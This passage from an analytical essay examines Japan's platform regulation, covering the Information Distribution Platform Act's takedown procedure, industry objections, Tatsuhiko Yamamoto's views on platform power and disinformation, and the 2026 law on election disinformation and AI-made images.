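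Each company must also publish its standards for removal in as much detail as possible, normally before it applies them. Once a year it must publish how many applications it received, what notices it sent and what it removed. These figures should show how often companies rely on the exceptions, which matters because a company could keep victims waiting by routinely announcing delays, yet meet every deadline.

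If a company neglects its duties, the minister can first recommend that it comply and then order it to. Defying an order is a crime, and a court can fine the company up to 100 million yen. That is a small sum for companies of this size, and the publicity may worry them more.

The penalties apply when a company fails to follow the procedure. The Act does not itself require the company to remove the dentist's post, but a court can still order its removal, or award damages if the company wrongly left it up.

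### The industry's objections in 2025

The Japan Association of New Economy's *Opinion on the Draft Rules and Guidelines* (2025), a response to the ministry's drafts, repeated the complaint that the basis for the seven-day deadline was weak. The Association doubted that a company could decide in that time whether an infringement was clear, and asked whether the notice had to give a decision or only report progress. The Act requires a decision unless an exception applies. The Association wanted the exceptions to cover applicants who give too little evidence.

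The Association also found the scope unclear. The rules did not define the "communication" between strangers that brings a service under the Act, and the Association asked whether the exemption for shopping sites covered those where individuals sell to one another. It also asked how much expertise the specialists needed. It saw a conflict between the demand for standards as specific as possible and the 2024 Third Report's assurance that they need not be excessively detailed. But the draft of that report had contained both phrases, as the Association had noted a year earlier.

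The Association also had two more fundamental objections. It feared that the ministry, by commenting on the companies' annual figures, would in practice decide what their removal rules contained, and that the companies would then no longer be regulating themselves, even though no official had ordered them to delete anything. The risk depends largely on whether the ministry comments only on missing information or also criticises the rules themselves.

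The other concerns the pressure to remove too much. The draft guidelines said that a platform could in some circumstances be an accessory to a user's crime. The Association warned that if companies thought they could easily become accessories, they would delete lawful posts to protect themselves, and it asked for narrower wording. The risk is real because a company can owe damages or face prosecution for posts it leaves up, and the Act's duty to explain removals only partly protects users from losing lawful posts.

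### Why most disinformation falls outside

The dentist can apply because the false claim infringes a particular person's rights. Most disinformation, like the post about the Kumamoto lion, has no such victim, so the seven-day procedure does not cover it.

The transparency duties are somewhat broader. A platform that bans false medical claims must publish that rule and report how it applies it, but the Act does not require platforms to have such a rule.

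At the group's last meeting, a month after the Noto earthquake of January 2024, Otani said the disaster had shown how much the problem of disinformation had changed. By then the ministry had a separate panel on disinformation. Yamamoto was chairing that panel's working group when it met in June 2024, according to the ministry's minutes.

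## Yamamoto's case on platform power and disinformation, 2021 to 2026

In the study group, Yamamoto mostly discussed particular measures. In his published work, he explains why he wanted them. He starts with the power of the platforms and treats disinformation largely as a product of how they earn money.

### Platforms as rivals of the state

Yamamoto takes his main image from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, with the state as Leviathan and the digital platforms as Behemoth. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes argued that people escape a war of all against all by submitting to a single sovereign. *Behemoth* is Hobbes's history of the English Civil War, in which preachers and Parliament broke the king's authority. Yamamoto used the image in a 2022 essay, "Leviathan versus Behemoth", and again in lectures published as *Cyber Security and Democracy*.

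The lectures describe platforms as a new private sovereign with its own law and order, and compare the result to a new Middle Ages. Medieval kings shared power with a Church that had its own laws and courts. A large social network also makes rules for its users, removes the posts or closes the accounts of people who break them, and decides their appeals. The comparison is limited because a network cannot imprison anyone and its users can leave, at least in principle. But a government is in a weak position to give orders to a network it relies on to reach its citizens.

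Yamamoto also discusses how Japan could adopt a "concordat model". Concordats are agreements between a state and the Catholic Church on what each controls. A similar agreement with platforms would fit the idea of co-regulation.

The rivalry became the theme of a four-volume series from Keio University Press. Yamamoto edited the first volume, *Platforms and States: How to Settle the Battle of Monsters*, with Pauline Türk of Université Côte d'Azur and Haluna Kawashima of Tohoku Fukushi University, according to Keio University's *Announcement of Publication* (2025). Another edition of the Japanese original came out on 30 September 2025, according to Université Côte d'Azur's *Platforms and States* (2026).

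Yamamoto and Kawashima (2025), in *Publication of the Series "Monsterizing Platform Power and Law"*, open their introduction to the series with Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the platform chief executives who attended it. The scene fits poorly with the image of the state and platforms as two monsters at war. A state and a platform that oppose each other may limit each other's power. If they become allies, neither will protect a user whom both would like to silence, and a third party must monitor any concordat between them.

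### Attention and the digital diet

Yamamoto begins his explanation of disinformation with an older theory of free speech, the marketplace of ideas, which holds that if the state stays out and ideas compete freely, people will eventually recognise the best ones. He announced the theory's decline in the title of a 2020 essay, "The Sunset of the Marketplace of Ideas", and blamed the combination of the attention economy and artificial intelligence.

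Posting is nearly free, so there is far more to read than anyone has time for, which makes attention scarce. Platforms that earn money from attention use software that predicts what each user is likely to look at and shows them more of it. Shock, novelty and anger hold attention well whether or not a post is true, and people who want an audience notice this. As a result, accuracy does little to help ideas compete.

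Eijiro Mizutani, a media law scholar at Kansai University, told a panel chaired by Yamamoto about a tutor whose YouTube lessons on English grammar had drawn a few dozen views each, according to the panel's *Final Report* (2024). When the tutor took up the claims of fraud in the 2020 American election, views rose more than a hundredfold, and some videos passed 100,000. The case shows how strong the temptation is even for someone with no evident political purpose, though a single example cannot establish how much disinformation starts this way.

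In January 2022 Yamamoto and the engineer Fujio Toriumi issued a joint statement, "Toward a Wholesome Platform for Speech: Digital Diet Declaration". Keio's Global Research Institute (KGRI) lists it among the working papers on its page for *Research Project Keio 2040 (Security)*. The statement was the basis of the "information health" proposal that the two made to the study group that April, which compares information with food. People offered unlimited sweets may eat badly even though they know better, and Yamamoto's lectures likewise stress the limits of reason and draw lessons from food education.

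Yamamoto rules out letting the government tell people what to read, though the comparison could easily justify it. As in the proposal to the study group, the law would require transparency, the platforms would take most of the other measures, and users would remain free to read what they like, even if their choices are unbalanced.

The comparison with nutrition is weak in one respect, because doctors can measure a vitamin deficiency but there is no agreed measure of a balanced supply of news. The study group had also heard that echo chambers and filter bubbles still had only a limited effect. The case for letting people switch off personalised recommendations rests on their freedom to choose, so it does not require a measure of balance, but a duty to make everyone's intake of news more varied would need much better evidence.

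### The panel for Yahoo's parent company

Z Holdings, then Yahoo's parent company, set up its panel on democracy in the digital age in January 2021, with Yamamoto in the chair. The other six members were

- Hajime Ogawa of the Mainichi newspaper;
- Manabu Shintani of the publisher Bungeishunju;
- Yuko Kawai, a lawyer;
- Tateshi Higuchi, a former head of the Tokyo police;
- Shuichiro Hoshi, a law professor;
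- Shinichi Yamaguchi, a researcher at the International University of Japan.

Its reports are collective and do not say which member proposed what.

The panel's *Interim Report* (2022), dated 29 June, covers false information whether or not anyone meant to deceive. It rejects the marketplace of ideas' assumptions that more information is always better and that readers can sort good from bad. The report credits this analysis to Sogabe, although it is close to Yamamoto's own. Because government intervention is dangerous to democracy, the panel gave platforms the main responsibility for repairing the system, possibly within a legal framework set by the state. It also warned that a platform could abuse this role and end up controlling speech.

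That warning is the closest the panel came to answering an objection to its approach. It seems odd to give platforms more responsibility for public debate if they are powerful enough to rival the state. The panel proposed transparency and neutrality as safeguards, but did not propose anyone to enforce them.

The panel was cautious about action against particular posts, because a company that deletes lawful falsehoods has no clear legal standard to follow and may delete too much. It suggested that anyone whose post a company removes should be able to appeal. As a milder measure, it suggested that platforms hide posts fact-checkers have found false but let users click to see them. It thought platforms might have to act before fact-checkers had finished when falsehoods threaten lives, elections or disaster relief, following rules worked out in advance.

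The panel's most practical idea was that platforms should cancel the income an article earned before a fact-checker found it false, as well as stopping later payments. Most people who read an article do so within a day, usually before a fact-checker has reported, so a platform that stops paying only after the check has already paid for most of the views. The panel admitted that this would not deter those who spread falsehoods for political ends, such as foreign governments.

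By the time of the final report, on 15 March 2024, mergers had turned Z Holdings into LY Corporation. The panel now defined democracy as reaching agreement through discussion based on basic facts. Among other things it asked platforms to

- reward good content by measures other than page views;
- pay less for clickbait and abuse, or hide or remove them, under published industry standards;
- help users to identify who is speaking and label content made by generative AI;
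- write rules for handing information to the government, and publish how they apply them;
- work with the government against foreign attacks on elections.

The report asked the government to debate how far private platforms should bear public responsibilities, and to reward good conduct as well as restrict bad conduct. It also wanted one authority to coordinate the defence against foreign information campaigns. Some members thought a degree of regulation needed discussion, but the report proposed no statute.

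The panel's most far-reaching argument was that some limits on the attention economy are compatible with democracy if a right to know that merely satisfies curiosity differs from a right to know that sustains democracy. But the two can be hard to separate, since gossip about a minister may only satisfy curiosity at first but later matter in an election. A rule based on this distinction would require the kind of judgement that Yamamoto did not want the state to make.

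The panel also doubted that voluntary measures would be enough. It cited a platform that checks 100 million items a day, and calculated that 99 percent accuracy would still leave about 10,000 bad items a day. That figure is right only if about one item in a hundred is bad. The platform would make a million wrong decisions a day in total, including good posts wrongly removed.

### Chairing the panel while questioning Yahoo

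The panel had existed for two months when the ministry's study group questioned Yahoo in March 2021. Yamamoto was therefore advising the parent company while helping to examine its subsidiary. Nobody hid this, and Yahoo mentioned the panel in open session. Yamamoto asked Yahoo a pointed question about publishing its criteria for choosing news publishers.

Beyond the panel, Z Holdings also commissioned a side study on democratic theory from KGRI, where Yamamoto is deputy director. The institute's platform project, which he leads, lists a public affairs manager from LY Corporation and an official from the ministry among its members. Amazon Japan's head of public policy was also a member until the end of 2023. Academics in this field often work with both the companies and their regulator.

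None of this shows that the company shaped his views. In April 2022, two months before the panel's interim report, he told the study group that the law should probably require transparency, a duty that would bind Yahoo as well. Several of the panel's proposals would also cost a platform money.

There is more reason for caution about the panel's praise. The final report commended LY Corporation's progress, including phone-number checks for people who comment on news and its support for fact-checking, after Yahoo and LINE described their own work, but it gave no independent measurement of the results. The company gave the Japan Fact-check Center 20 million yen in fiscal 2022 but only 5 million the year after. Two panel members also worked for news publishers, which could gain from the suggestion that platforms pay more for articles based on reporting.

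### From the 2024 expert report to the election law

The ministry's separate panel on disinformation, whose working group Yamamoto chaired, published a draft report for comment in July 2024 and the final version that September. The report proposed removing illegal content and suspending accounts, and cutting off advertising income for content that is harmful but legal. The Z Holdings panel had made much the same distinction two years earlier. The ministry's report was also a collective work, so its proposals cannot be attributed to Yamamoto just because he chaired the working group.

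Cutting off income leaves the post up, so it restricts speech less than removal does. It still requires someone to decide which legal posts are harmful, and it has no effect on people who post for free.

The debate then turned to elections, and by November 2025 lawmakers were calling for tighter rules. Allegations had spread that people used AI-generated content to smear candidates in the ruling party's 2025 leadership contest, and similar allegations followed the February 2026 parliamentary elections, according to *Japan Tightens Social Media Rules For Elections* (2026), an AFP report carried by Channels Television. A lower house committee unanimously passed a bill on 25 June 2026, the Communist Party's newspaper *Shimbun Akahata* (2026) reported, and the Diet enacted it on 13 July.

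The law amends both the election law and the Information Distribution Platform Act, and takes effect on 1 March 2027. People who distribute AI-made or AI-altered images for campaigning will have to label them. Large platforms will have to reduce the harm from illegal, false or distorted information that may make an election unfair, and publish a yearly account of what they did. The duty covers thirteen companies after the ministry added four to its list on 31 August 2026, including the operators of pixiv and note, according to INTERNET Watch's report on the designations (2026).

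This is a change from the 2020 Final Report, which left election integrity to others and proposed no law on disinformation. In elections only, platforms now have a legal duty to act on falsehoods, even lawful ones. The duty still does not cover claims about false cures, earthquake rumours or advertising fraud. The entrepreneur Yusaku Maezawa lost a court case against Meta over such fraud, according to press reports in November 2026.

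The ministry published a draft guideline on 23 October and invited comments until 24 November. Kanehiro Akinai's *Draft Guideline on Election Disinformation* (2026) summarises the guideline's nine groups of recommended measures. Platforms could stop paying people who post harmful election content, or review payments tied to views. They could detect unlabelled AI images and warn users, show official sources first, rank false posts lower, and act against mass posting by automated accounts. Each company decides which measures to use.

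This broadly resembles the arrangement Yamamoto described in 2022. But the bill came from a cross-party council of lawmakers, and the resemblance does not show that they took the idea from him.

### Too much state, or too little?

Any duty of this kind raises free-speech concerns under Article 21 of the Constitution. Without censoring any posts itself, the state could still frighten companies into deleting lawful ones, particularly when the law covers information that "distorts" facts. A candidate might consider a hostile but fair summary of their record distorted.

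To address this objection, the draft does not call for the removal of individual posts, and it describes needless removal as inappropriate where other means exist. Under the draft, platforms should not discriminate between opinions without good reason, and should preferably publish their criteria in advance and explain their actions to the people affected. The draft deliberately omits a list of harmful posts because companies might treat one as an instruction to delete. Companies face no penalty for their choice of measures, and officials are to be careful about investigating that choice.

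These safeguards are substantial, but politicians keep an unusual influence over rules that cover posts about themselves and their challengers. The minister issues the guideline, and future revisions are to follow agreements in the cross-party council. Under the draft, malicious abuse of candidates, including sitting members of the Diet, can fall within the duty if it uses false or distorted facts and may make the election unfair.

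In a September interview with *Toyo Keizai* (2026), Yoshimasa Hayashi, then the minister, said that the government could hardly step in to call a post false, even if it was an obvious lie during a campaign. Hayashi cited the freedom of political activity and expression, and recalled how the pre-war Home Ministry had interfered in elections. Yamamoto sets a similar limit on the state.

The interviewers raised the opposite worry, that an annual report will deter nobody during a campaign. Hayashi conceded that elections end very quickly and that falsehoods are hard to deal with in time. J-CAST News (2026) also doubted that a law without penalties, which left matters to the companies, would be effective. It interviewed Kazunori Kawamura, a professor at Takushoku University, who wanted election commissions, the police and platforms to work together. Such cooperation might speed up the response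 to threats and other crimes, but bringing the police into disputes about lawful falsehoods would revive the danger Hayashi described.

The complaint about penalties is only partly right, because the law can punish a company for hiding what it did, though not for openly reporting that it did little. A company that fails to report to the minister when asked, or reports falsely, faces a fine of up to 500,000 yen. If it breaks the duty to publish and then defies an order, the fine can reach 100 million yen. According to AFP, the Nikkei newspaper suggested that Japan may have avoided stronger penalties to escape the friction with Washington that European fines had caused.

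Disclosure by the companies will work only if outsiders can check what they publish. The journalist Daisuke Furuta supports the draft's approach, but argues in *Will Social Media Rules Work, and Who Will Check?* (2026) that Japan lacks the means to test it. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow posts, in August 2024, and X now charges heavily for data. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to get platform data, but Japan has no equivalent.

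Furuta's example is the election for governor of Okinawa. Six regional newspapers used data collected by Yuya Shibuya of the University of Tokyo to examine 7,819 YouTube videos with about 183 million views. The official accounts of the two main candidates drew only 1.5 percent of those views. Of the 100 most-watched videos, 60 were negative about Denny Tamaki and none was positive about him. None was negative about his main rival, Genta Koja. These figures show what a voter was likely to see on YouTube, which a company's count of removed posts would miss. They do not measure disinformation, because a negative video may be accurate.

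The draft asks companies to assess their own measures as critically and objectively as they can. It recommends that they work with outside researchers but does not give those researchers a right to the data. Yamamoto's 2022 proposal relied on outside checks and audits. The nationwide local elections in spring 2027 will be the first large test of the law, and the companies will mostly be assessing their own performance.
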